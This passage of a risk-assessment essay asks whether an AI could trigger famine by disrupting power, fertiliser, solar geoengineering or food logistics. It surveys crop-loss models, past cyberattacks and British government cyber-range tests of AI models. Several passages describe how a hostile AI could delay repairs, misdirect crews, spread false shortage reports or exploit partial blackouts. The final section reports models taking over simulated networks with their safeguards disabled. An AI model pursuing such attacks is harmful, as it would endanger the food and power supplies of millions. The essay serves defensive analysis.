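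An AI in charge of the programme could also cool the planet too much. That mistake would be easier to correct, since the extra cooling would fade within a year or two after the AI stopped releasing particles, but one or two cold summers could still ruin harvests. Too much cooling might also hurt the AI, because the particles reduce the sunlight reaching solar panels.

The flights might stop even if no AI targeted them. Tang and Kemp, in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, argue that aerosol injection could help with climate change but would itself be a source of catastrophic risk. A large enough shock of another kind could end the programme, adding a second disaster to the first. An AI that caused a long blackout for other reasons might ground the aircraft without meaning to. The people who would normally restart the flights would then be busy trying to restore electricity and food supplies.

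A rebound of 2°C would probably not cause extinction. It is a third of the 6°C that Balbi and Lingam treat as dangerous to biodiversity, and people already live in climates that differ by far more. Famine is a more realistic fear, because farmers would have only a few years to adapt their crops, irrigation and seed supplies. Some of the damage could also be permanent. Warming can tip some parts of the climate system, called tipping elements, into changes that then continue on their own. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* reports that six of 16 known tipping elements are likely to tip at 1.5 to 2°C of warming. These include coral reefs and the great ice sheets, though the ice sheets would take a very long time to collapse.

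No country currently runs a solar geoengineering programme large enough to offset much warming, so an AI could not cause rapid warming by shutting one down. If governments start such a programme, a second fleet of aircraft under separate human control would be a better safeguard than a plan to phase the programme out gradually, because a gradual phase-out works only while the aircraft can still fly.

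## Models of a collapse in food production

Hunger would probably cause most of the deaths from a sudden stop to solar geoengineering, a power failure that lasted for years, or a war that filled the upper atmosphere with soot. Researchers have modelled the last two, usually with solar storms or nuclear weapons in mind. Their results would also apply to such a disaster caused by an AI, if an AI could cause one.

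### How a power failure reaches the dinner table

A typical wheat farm in Europe or North America depends on diesel, factory-made fertiliser and pesticides. Many farms also use electric pumps for irrigation. Without power, refineries and fertiliser plants stop, and farmers can use only the fuel and fertiliser already in storage. People also need electricity and fuel to mill grain, refrigerate milk and drive food to the shops, so cities could go hungry long before the next harvest.

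In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) modelled the links between the electricity grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce. They checked the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts, then simulated two disasters in the United States. After a severe cyberattack, with power restored within weeks or months, Americans would eat much less, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if people shared the food fairly. If an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion caused damage that took a year to repair, there could be famine.

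The severity of a collapse in food production depends heavily on how quickly engineers can restore power. Large transformers are often custom-made and take 12 to 24 months to produce, as Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) note in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. A blackout that leaves the equipment intact could therefore end much sooner than one that destroys it. A long blackout may also be worse for highly digitised societies, where food systems coped much less well in the simulations in *What happens when the machines stop*.

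The war with Iran has been a partial test of losing one input, fertiliser. Before the war, about a third of seaborne fertiliser passed through the Strait of Hormuz (NPR, *How a fertilizer shortage caused by the Iran war*, 2026). *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* (Rahman, 2026) describes warnings of smaller harvests. If all fertiliser shipments through the strait fell by the same 70%, seaborne supplies would shrink by about 23%. The price of urea, a common nitrogen fertiliser, reached its highest level since 2022 (World Bank, *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*). Even so, the UN's food agency expected the second-largest cereal harvest on record in 2026 (EconoTimes, *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks*, 2026).

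That is reassuring about a shortage of one input in one year. But the worst effects may come in 2027, and most of the world's farmers have still had electricity, tractors and some fertiliser throughout the crisis.

### Harvests without industry

Moersdorf's team modelled what would happen to farming if electricity, and the industry that depends on it, failed worldwide. Food researchers call this "global catastrophic infrastructure loss", or global infrastructure loss for short. Four of the team's five members belong to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that looks for ways to prevent famine in such disasters. ALLFED researchers have also written much of the other work on infrastructure loss, so agreement among these studies is weaker confirmation than agreement among separate groups would be.

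The team studied wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. It divided the world into a grid of squares about 9 kilometres across at the equator, and gathered data for each on yields, nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. It then fitted this equation to each crop:

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Each x is a condition in the square, such as the amount of nitrogen, and each β measures how strongly that condition is associated with a higher or lower yield. Because the left side is a logarithm, a change in one input changes the yield by a percentage rather than a fixed number of tonnes. For example, going from the most irrigation to none cuts the predicted maize yield by 40%. The team fitted the equations to 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%.

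The disaster has two phases. In the first year, farmers still have fuel. The world stores diesel equivalent to about 147 million tonnes of oil, and farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, so tractors could run for just over a year if they got nearly all the diesel. Fertiliser factories have stopped, leaving a surplus of 14.5 million tonnes of nitrogen, about 12% of the usual 119 million. Powered irrigation pumps have stopped too. People slaughter most of their livestock for food, so there is less manure.

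From the second year, the fuel, fertiliser and pesticides are gone. Cattle pull the ploughs, with one animal for every five hectares. Each animal's manure contains about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year, or about 8 kilograms per hectare.

| | Loss of yield in the first year | Loss of yield from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
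| North America and Oceania | about 30% | about 48% |
| Europe and South America | about 25% | about 44% |
| Asia | about 32% (average of both phases) | about 32% (average of both phases) |
| Africa | about 26% (average of both phases) | about 26% (average of both phases) |

Soybeans would do well at first because they can take nitrogen from the air. The most intensively farmed regions, such as Central Europe, could lose up to 75% of their yields. Most African countries would lose far less because their farmers buy few of these inputs, but the continent as a whole would still lose about a quarter.

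The true losses would probably be larger. The model leaves out seeds, for lack of data, although most maize farmers plant hybrid varieties and buy new seed each year. It also doesn't account for whether farmers know how to work without machines. The world has several times as many cattle as it would need to plough all its cropland at this rate, but few of the cattle have ever pulled a plough, and few of their owners have steered one. An earlier estimate, based on pre-industrial yields, put the loss at 60%.

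A more basic problem is that the equations compare places that use many inputs today with places that use few, where farmers have had generations to adapt. A farm in Iowa that lost its tractors would not become a well-run low-input farm within a year. The figures for Africa are especially uncertain, because data were missing for many squares there and the model predicts very low yields poorly. The model also predicts that rice would grow about 10% better without pesticides. The team was surprised by this result, which may come from mismatched data.

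### From lost crops to missing meals

The four crops supply 57% of the calories people eat. If their yields fell by 40% and nothing else changed, the loss would be

0.57 × 0.40 ≈ 0.23,

or 23% of the world's calories. Other crops would probably suffer as well, and if they all fell by the same amount, the loss would be 40%.

However, people don't eat everything they grow. García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, report that animal feed takes 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and that biofuels and other uses take another 9%. Feeding crops to animals wastes most of their energy. A chicken eats about 8 calories for each one it provides, and a cow more than 30. If people ate all these crops themselves, the calories available to them would rise by about 70%. With a 40% loss of every crop, the supply would then be

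1.7 × 0.6 = 1.02,

slightly more than today. With a 48% loss it would be 88% of today's supply, and with a 60% loss, 68%.

In theory, the world could lose two-fifths of its crops without running short of calories, but farmers would have to slaughter billions of animals quickly and, with little fuel, somebody would have to move the maize from feedlots to hungry people. Stored food would give them some time. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that global reserves would last four to seven months. The reserves would help most if the power failed just after a harvest.

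### Who would still sell food

Countries that import much of their food would depend on what others were willing to sell. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) combines the yield losses from the second phase of Moersdorf's model with records of which countries traded the four crops in 2022. It compares the result with the effects of lost sunlight after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that put 37 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. The two disasters reduce wheat yields by similar amounts in the median country.

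Most countries would lose 25 to 50% of their food imports after the infrastructure loss, and 50 to 100% after the war. Imports would fall further after the war mainly because cold does the most damage at high northern latitudes, where Canada, Russia and the United States grow much of the wheat that other countries buy. A loss of industry affects exporters more evenly, and Russia would do relatively well because its farmers use less fertiliser than those in the United States or Central Europe.

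The team also tested what would happen if countries stopped trading altogether. When they dropped out at random, the network weakened slowly. When the most active exporters dropped out first, it collapsed after 10 to 20% of them had gone. An adversary able to choose its targets could therefore cause more hunger than a natural disaster of the same size.

The model assumes that if a country's harvest falls by 30%, its exports fall by 30% too. Governments would probably cut exports by more. Suppose a country grows 100 million tonnes of grain, eats 80 million and exports 20 million. After a 30% loss it has 70 million tonnes. In the model it would still export 14 million, leaving 56 million for its own people. A government that fed its own citizens first would export nothing, even after a loss of only 20%.

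Jehn and colleagues accept this, and describe their results as the least disruption to expect. They also leave out the loss of transport, and think that including it could make infrastructure loss the worse of the two disasters. Countries can also copy each other's export bans, as they did on a much smaller scale in the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008.

### Famine after nuclear war

The harvest figures for the soot scenario come from a model that the climate scientist Lili Xia and nine colleagues published in 2022. Their study remains the main estimate of how many people a nuclear war could starve. They modelled six wars that put from 5 million to 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. They used a climate model to calculate how much darker, colder and drier the world would become, and crop and fishery models to estimate how much food could be produced in those conditions. They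 then worked out how many people each country could feed.

With 5 million tonnes of soot, the four main crops would provide about 7% fewer calories over the first five years. That would be a bigger drop than any since the UN's records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, from a war between the United States and Russia, the loss would reach about 90% in the third and fourth years.

In the war that produces 37 million tonnes of soot, about 127 million people die in the attacks, and more than 2 billion have no food by the end of the second year. In the largest war, the figures are 360 million and more than 5 billion. Hunger would therefore kill roughly 15 times as many people as the attacks. But more than a billion people would survive the largest famine, which is consistent with RAND's view that nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction.

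These death tolls depend heavily on how people behave. Xia's team assumed that international trade stops, that stored food is gone after the first year, and that each country gives some people just enough to live on and the rest nothing. They also calculated that there would be enough food for everyone, even with 47 million tonnes of soot, if countries shared food equally, wasted none of it and ate all the crops they now feed to animals.

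*Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Morgan Rivers and colleagues, which found that continued trade and rapid adaptation could prevent many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths. According to García Martínez and colleagues, eating feed and biofuel crops, rationing, managing stocks well and wasting less would raise the food supply in the largest war from 15% to 51% of what humanity needs. The rest would have to come from unusual sources. Jehn adds that almost nobody has studied how countries could keep trading after such a war, so the optimistic result shows that enough food could exist but doesn't establish whether people would share it.

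Scientists also disagree about the soot. It would cool the whole planet only if city fires were intense enough to lift it above the weather, where rain can't wash it out. Published estimates of the chance of a nuclear winter range from impossible to guaranteed. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that researchers at universities and civilian laboratories mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it.

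Ross suspects that the weapons laboratories' interests influence their conclusions. That is a good reason to check their calculations, but it doesn't prove them wrong. Outsiders have had trouble checking them because the data and code are hard to obtain. Many of the other side's studies reuse the same few climate simulations, which is also a weakness.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, did not choose between the two sides. It recommended that different research groups run their models on the same war scenarios and compare the results. The National Academies found the greatest uncertainty in the first step, how cities burn, and the last, how ecosystems and people respond. At the launch, the organisation also urged researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA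 and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

### Disease in the fields

García Martínez and colleagues include crop diseases, pests and hardy new weeds among the threats to the world's food, but there are no global models of them comparable to those for soot and blackouts. The main worry is genetic uniformity, because when most farmers plant nearly identical seed, a disease that can infect one field can infect almost all of them. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because most of the seed shared an inherited weakness. Two years later, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that most major American crops were genetically uniform and therefore vulnerable. Jehn and colleagues still describe a lack of diversity at every level of the food system, from seed varieties to trading companies.

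The same case shows why a disease of one crop would probably not starve the world. American seed companies switched to resistant maize, and the next harvest recovered. Most crop diseases infect one species or a few related ones, so farmers can plant something else. A disease would do far more harm if it arrived during another disaster, when nobody could breed or deliver new seed.

"Mirror" bacteria might not have that limit. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed or right-handed form, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, so one microbe could endanger all three. They thought making one was at least ten years away, and recommended that nobody try unless strong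 evidence showed it would be safe.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so the warning is based on theory and on studies of the bacterium's separate parts. If the scientists are right, it would be one of the few biological threats to both people and their food supply. The threat does not depend on armed machines, but creating the bacterium would currently take skilled people years of work in well-equipped laboratories. Some of the people best able to do that work signed the warning.

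### Seaweed, leaves and hand tools

Resilient foods are unusual food sources that could fill the gap after a large war. García Martínez and colleagues define them as foods that could feed a significant share of humanity, remain in production when resources are short, and expand before stored food runs out. Candidates, some of which need very little sunlight, include seaweed, crops in simple greenhouses, sugar from plant fibre, and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas.

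Many of them need industry, though, and would be of little use in a worldwide blackout. People would then rely on simpler methods, such as extracting nutrients from leaves, and above all on pre-industrial farming. Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, concluded that non-industrial methods could feed everyone on Earth several times over. That seems too optimistic as a forecast, because it adds up what the methods could produce, while survival would depend on how many people learned them before the food ran out.

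Moersdorf and colleagues suggest preparing by relying less on bought inputs, for example through organic farming or more small farms. They acknowledge that organic farms need more land for the same harvest and that small farms cope less well with local disasters. Justus Wesseler, an agricultural economist quoted in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* (2024), says organic agriculture is not the solution, because farmers respond to economic incentives and need room to develop new methods.

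Wesseler is probably right that few farmers will accept smaller harvests every year to insure against a disaster they may never see. Some other measures cost less. Many governments require fuel companies to use a fixed amount of biofuel whatever the harvest, and García Martínez and colleagues propose suspending such rules in a crisis. The maize used for American biofuel in 2022 contained enough calories for about 600 million people. A rule that released this maize in an emergency would work like a large food reserve, without the need for storage.

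### An adversary that keeps interfering

None of this research estimates whether an AI could cause such a disaster. Moersdorf and colleagues name coordinated cyberattacks as one of four possible causes, along with solar storms, high-altitude nuclear explosions and extreme pandemics, and note that attacks on power systems have so far been limited in scope. García Martínez and colleagues call AI a possible risk factor, and *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) lists it alongside war and volcanoes. Being included in such a list is very weak evidence that AI could cause a collapse in food production. The models start after the power has failed or soot has entered the atmosphere, so Moersdorf and colleagues' yield estimates would be the same whether an AI or a solar storm had caused the blackout.

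After a solar storm passes, people can adapt to a situation that has stopped getting worse. An AI might still be active after the initial damage, and no published food model includes an opponent that responds to what people do. In the model by Blouin and colleagues, a few months without power leads to a hard winter and a year leads to a famine, so an AI could cause a famine just by delaying repairs. It might also spread false reports of shortages, which could persuade governments to ban exports.

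Some responses to a food crisis are more exposed to such interference than others. The last column of this table is a judgement based on how each response works, since nobody has tested their exposure.

| Response | After a loss of power | After a loss of sunlight | Exposure to interference through computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating stored food | Lasts for months if people can move it | Lasts for months | Low for the food, higher for deliveries |
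| Eating feed and biofuel crops | Helps if transport works | Helps most before yields collapse | Moderate, through markets and transport |
| Making food in factories | Mostly impossible | Could supply a large share after rapid construction | High |
| Farming with animals, hand tools and saved seed | The main source of food | Too cold in many regions | Very low |

An AI without armed machines would have little power over the last of these. It could not stop a farmer from ploughing with an ox, whereas armed machines could burn the field. An AI that blacked out the whole world would also lose most of its ability to interfere, because it would have few working computers left to act through.

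A partial collapse might therefore give an AI more opportunities than a total one. Suppose half of a continent has power for six hours a day. Officials use computers to ration food, repair crews get their instructions by telephone, and data centres have priority for electricity because so much depends on them. An AI with access to those systems could keep sending the crews to the wrong places. The officials could stop it by going back to paper lists and radios, provided someone still knew where the grain was stored.

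## Past attacks and failures in food, power and water systems

Operators have already ended one blackout caused by a cyberattack by going back to manual work. On 23 December 2015, the attack cut off power to more than 225,000 customers in Ukraine, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems. A customer is usually a household or a business, so probably well over half a million people lost power. The attackers hit three regional companies, which restored power within a few hours, eWeek reports. Staff had to restore the substations by hand, according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, a case study from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO.

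Full recovery took much longer. In February 2016 the American team found that all three companies were still working "under constrained operations", according to a statement quoted by Tripwire (2016). The US government and private firms had offered to help find the cause, according to a joint report by SANS and E-ISAC, two organisations that took part in the analysis.

A British case from July 2026 took longer to fix but affected far fewer people. Suspected Iranian hackers shut down a small power plant for four days (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*). The attack did not noticeably affect the national supply. Nobody has published how the operators restarted the plant, but a former adviser to GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, thought four days might be a quick recovery.

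Attacks on water supplies have done little known harm so far. In December 2023, one left fewer than 200 homes in the west of Ireland without water for two days while staff repaired the system. A much broader wave reached the United States in July 2026 but caused no known water shortage. It hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota within two days, but the state's IT agency knew of no city that had asked residents to change how they used water (Vicens, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*, 2026). The agency said this only a day after the attacks, so it couldn't rule out later problems. At least 12 states reported attacks (CBS News, *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*, 2026), and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, later put the number of systems targeted that month at over 100 (Kovacs, *CISA*, 2026).

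### Slaughterhouses, wholesalers and freezers

On 30 May 2021, a ransomware attack closed a major Canadian plant and the five largest American beef plants owned by JBS, the world's biggest meat company (Reuters, *JBS paid $11M to end cyberattack*, 2021). In a ransomware attack, criminals disable a company's computers and demand money. About a fifth of American beef production stopped. Thousands of employees lost shifts, but all the plants were fully operational by 3 June, according to Pork Business' *JBS Paid $11 Million In Ransom to Cyber Criminals*.

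JBS had already restarted most of its meat plants when it paid the $11 million ransom, hoping to make sure that nobody had stolen its data (The Nation Thailand, *JBS paid $11 million in ransom after hackers shut down meat plants*). The company recovered quickly largely because its backup servers were unaffected (Fortune, 2021). Its core systems were also unaffected, which JBS said had greatly reduced the impact (OCCRP, *JBS Paid $11 Million Ransom to Russian Hackers*). Frozen meat keeps for months, so shops could cope with a four-day stoppage.

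United Natural Foods, an American wholesaler, is the main supplier of Whole Foods supermarkets and delivers to more than 30,000 shops and other sites. On 5 June 2025 it discovered intruders in its computers and shut down some of its systems to contain the intrusion. Staff used workarounds to fill orders, but some shelves emptied. The company took about three weeks to restore its main ordering and invoicing systems, and it estimated its lost sales at $350 million to $400 million. Nobody counted the shoppers who went without something, but most could buy other food or go to another shop.

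The wholesaler caused part of the stoppage itself, as a precaution. The Dutch supermarket group Ahold Delhaize did the same in October 2026, which halted home deliveries and disrupted some supplies to shops. Such shutdowns are often sensible, but they mean an intruder can interrupt food deliveries without being able to control them. An AI might cause similar interruptions just by convincing companies that it was inside their computers, at least for as long as they believed it.

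Probably the most serious attack on a food system in 2026 happened in France the same week. Early on 12 October, refrigerators overheated in about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, according to ABC News' *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets* (2026). Associated Press' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026) reports that the refrigerators reached 50°C for about six hours and that one chain lost "tens of millions of euros" in a day. Two days later, staff were refilling the shelves. The finance minister said France's food supplies were not at risk.

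People limited some of the damage that night. At one Paris supermarket, an alarm at four in the morning came early enough to save most of the fruit and vegetables, but not the frozen food. Another chain kept the refrigeration running in most of its 80 affected shops. Three weeks later, similar attacks hit five more European countries. One chain had trouble in several dozen shops in Belgium and Luxembourg, but its distribution centres and deliveries carried on as normal, according to Associated Press' *Supermarket freezers in several European countries hit by apparent cyberattacks* (2026). The chain could therefore replace the food it had thrown away.

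By mid-October nobody had publicly identified the attackers in the French case. A former official of the country's cybersecurity agency thought they could be anyone from a state-sponsored group to an angry student. None of the accounts blames a self-directed AI, but this is weaker evidence against its involvement than in the older cases, because no culprit has been named.

### Failures with no attacker

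The largest blackout in this section was not caused by an attack. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal, home to about 55 million people, lost power within seconds. That is about 80 times as many people as the 2015 Ukrainian blackout affected, even counting three people for each Ukrainian customer. Trains stopped, mobile networks failed as their batteries ran down, and Spanish authorities investigated several deaths, including those of three members of one family who had breathed fumes from a generator.

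Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. Voltage in the grid had risen too high, which made power plants disconnect automatically, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. These disconnections spread the blackout but protected most of the equipment. Engineers restarted the grid in sections, using electricity from France and Morocco and from hydroelectric dams that can start without outside power. They restored power to the whole transmission network within about 16 hours.

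In July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent its customers a faulty software update that made Windows computers crash and fail to restart. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The failure still grounded flights, forced hospitals to postpone operations and interrupted some emergency telephone lines around the world.

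CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix the computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time, often in person, and it took about ten days to get nearly all of them working again. Delta, an American airline, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because it struggled to get its crews back in the right places. Computers that didn't use CrowdStrike's product, or didn't run Windows, kept working.

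More recently, a series of failures in November 2026 stopped American flights for hours and took down Microsoft services for a day. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials found no evidence of malice or of a connection between the failures. The president blamed the flight stoppage on "very, very old equipment that had a heart attack". When breakdowns are this common, people may lose time working out whether they are under attack.

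### Sri Lanka without fertiliser

A lost harvest takes longer to replace than lost power, which can return within a day. In May 2021 Sri Lanka's government banned imports of synthetic fertiliser and pesticides, with the declared aim of making all the country's farms organic. Two million farmers had a few months to change how they worked. After protests, the government lifted most of the ban that autumn, but farmers were already planting the year's main rice crop without the usual fertiliser.

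A United Nations mission estimated that Sri Lanka grew about 3 million tonnes of rice in 2022, roughly 40% less than the year before. The country had grown nearly all its own rice but now had to import large amounts. The UN also estimated that about 6.3 million of its 22 million people could no longer count on getting enough food.

The ban doesn't explain all of this. Sri Lanka was also running out of foreign currency, so after the ban ended it couldn't afford enough fertiliser or tractor fuel. Its experience is therefore weaker evidence about losing fertiliser alone, but perhaps better evidence about losing several inputs together. Sri Lanka's harvest fell further than the 32 to 35% that Moersdorf and colleagues' model predicts for rice, although the country still had some fuel and fertiliser. One country in a financial crisis can't show that the model is wrong, but the result is consistent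 with the suspicion that its figures are too optimistic.

Mass famine did not follow, mainly because other countries still had rice to sell and money to lend. India, for example, provided credit for food and fertiliser. If the whole world lost its fertiliser, no neighbour could provide this help.

Sri Lanka's government harmed farmers with a bad decision, which it made against the advice of many of its own agricultural scientists. An AI that a government trusted for advice could do the same damage without hacking anything. Officials could still reverse the policy, as Sri Lanka's did within seven months, but even a prompt reversal may come too late for that season's crop.

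### Why the damage stayed limited

The equipment survived nearly all the attacks and technical failures, so engineers had to restart substations and slaughterhouses rather than rebuild them. Spare machinery therefore mattered less than one might expect, and the most useful spare in these cases was JBS's backup of its data. Recovery would have taken much longer if a large transformer had burned out, because replacements are slow to make.

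Manual control helped in Ukraine and Pennsylvania. When attackers interfered with a Pennsylvania pumping station in November 2023, staff ran it by hand and customers kept their water.

Variety among systems protected far more places than repair crews did. About 93% of French supermarkets escaped the October attack, and the supplier of the refrigeration software said most of the affected systems were old products. The British grid had so many other power stations that losing a small one made no visible difference.

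Help from outside shortened the Iberian blackout and kept Sri Lanka fed.

Motive is harder to assess, because few attackers explain themselves. Criminals who want a ransom need a victim that can recover and pay, so they have little reason to do permanent damage. According to CCDCOE, the most likely aim in Ukraine was to test a remote operation against the energy system. Dan Bird, a security executive quoted by Zorz, says cyberattacks let adversaries have a strategic effect "below the threshold of war", which suggests that a state using them this way wants to stay below that threshold. Most recorded attacks were therefore by people who did not want mass death, and they are much weaker evidence of what someone who did want it could achieve.

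### If an AI acted in many places at once

Outside help would probably be disrupted first, because it depends on another place being unaffected. Spain could draw on France because the blackout had barely affected the French grid. A neighbour in the same trouble would keep its electricity and engineers at home.

Safety margins could also fail, because operators generally run a grid so that it can lose any one large component without a blackout, but not necessarily several together. An engineering expert makes this point about Ireland in O'Keeffe (2026), *Ireland could face 'total blackout' after coordinated power grid sabotage, expert warns*. Software copies can easily act in many places at once, which is hard for human teams, though the American water attacks showed that it is possible.

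Repairs by hand would still work, but they would take longer. Suppose a country has 50 crews, and each can restore two sites a day. If 30 sites fail, the crews finish within a day. If 3,000 fail, they need

3,000 ÷ (50 × 2) = 30 days.

To keep the repair crews busy for a year, 36,500 sites would have to fail. This estimate is crude, because crews would repair the most important sites first and train more people meanwhile. The length of the outage matters because in Blouin and colleagues' simulations, famine occurred only when repairs took a year. To cause famine this way, an AI would have to disable far more sites than anyone has so far, or make repairs much slower.

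An AI might slow repair crews by attacking the same sites again. Crews could prevent that by leaving the repaired equipment disconnected from the network and running it by hand, and an AI without armed machines could not drive them away. Manual operation could fail if a utility had relied on an AI for so long that nobody remembered how to run the pumps, but regular drills could preserve those skills.

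Variety in equipment would protect people less against an AI than against human attackers, who need time to learn each kind, because many copies of a capable AI could study many kinds at once. Human attackers are already targeting a wider range of equipment. Vicens reports that an American government warning about Iranian-affiliated hackers covered equipment from one manufacturer in April 2026 and from several by July. Operators may also reduce the variety themselves. If hundreds of water companies put the same AI model in charge of their pumps, one fault in the model, even an accidental one, could affect all of them, much as one faulty update affected 8.5 million computers.

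An AI might not want money, or might want it only to buy something else. It would then lack the criminal's reason to leave a victim able to recover. It might still avoid cutting the power its own processors need, but that restraint would not protect frozen food.

No computer can reach food already in warehouses and kitchens, but one may be able to disrupt its transport. Dutch supermarkets rely on several deliveries a day, and after the October attacks Pieter Zwaan, a researcher quoted by Associated Press, said that they could not order and deliver that often without IT and electricity. A report he co-wrote recommends that households keep eight days of food instead of the three that the Dutch government advises. Eight days of food would have lasted through the JBS closure and the Iberian blackout, but not through the three-week disruption at United Natural Foods. Defenders could also use their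 own AI to find faults and plan repairs, if they could trust it.

### Eleven years without a catastrophe

No cyberattack has caused mass death in the eleven years since the Ukrainian blackout, but that record alone cannot confidently rule out even a high yearly risk. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were p each year, the chance of seeing none in eleven years would be (1 − p)^11, which stays above 5% for any p up to about 24%. Engineers have much better reasons to think the true risk has been far lower, such as the way grids protect their own equipment. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, which is doubtful while AI systems are improving so fast.

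New kinds of failure still occur. The blackout in Spain and Portugal was the first one European grid operators had recorded that was caused by a chain of rising voltages. Anyone who had judged the grid's safety only from past blackouts would have missed this risk.

No past event has matched the feared one, which would be global and sustained, with an opponent that changes its methods as people recover. CrowdStrike's error was worldwide, but it stopped spreading within hours and did not change as people fixed it. Sri Lanka's shortage lasted more than a year but was limited to one country. Nobody has therefore observed how a society copes when all its usual sources of help fail together and keep failing.

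The closest precedent for a sustained, adaptive attack is Russia's use of missiles and drones against Ukraine's power system. Russia has struck repeatedly since October 2022, changing its tactics as Ukraine repaired the damage. In the spring of 2024 alone, Ukraine lost about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, about half of the previous winter's peak demand. It has kept going with rolling blackouts, imported electricity and donated equipment. By comparison, the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid left some customers without power for a few hours. That attack may understate what software can do if it was only a test, but so far explosives have done far more lasting damage to power systems than software has.

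## Controlled tests of what AI systems can do and will do

People chose the targets in every cyberattack above that investigators have explained, so those cases show little about what an AI would do with the same access. Researchers study that question in simulations, where a bad decision should not hurt anyone.

Researchers test a model's capability (what it can do) separately from its propensity (what it will do). They test whether a model can break into a network by telling it to try. To test whether it would harm somebody, they put the means within its reach and watch what it does. A model can therefore produce a worrying result on either test without being dangerous, because it might not be inclined to use a harmful skill, or might choose to do harm but lack the skill to carry it out.

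### Breaking into simulated networks

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One of its first two ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's office network. An attack on it has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant to power and water because it includes an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack.

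Models improved quickly on Cooling Tower. In early 2026, Folkerts and colleagues reported that the best models completed fewer than two of the seven steps on average. In April, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's newest model still could not finish. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the test did not show how well it would handle the industrial equipment. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the same model had finished it in three of ten attempts.

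Three out of ten is more worrying than it sounds, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 30% chance and failures cost nothing, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%.

At a real plant, failures would probably alert the staff. These two ranges had no defenders and did not penalize a model for actions likely to set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network. Many real plants have mechanical safety devices, such as relief valves, that work without a computer.

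On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from "Zero Energy", its hardest range so far. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a way in, so a model has to find unintended weaknesses. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power.

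The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI builds into the public version. No security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. Despite its name, Zero Energy imitates a company's network, not a power station. It is still relevant to power stations, because the people who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 got in through office computers. The office computers were also the part of Cooling Tower where the Anthropic model had failed in April. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's cybersecurity agency responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

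The institute also estimates the length of cyber task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, which means an increase of

2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9 times a year.

Two models then beat even that trend. They did so well on the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, that the test could barely measure their ability.

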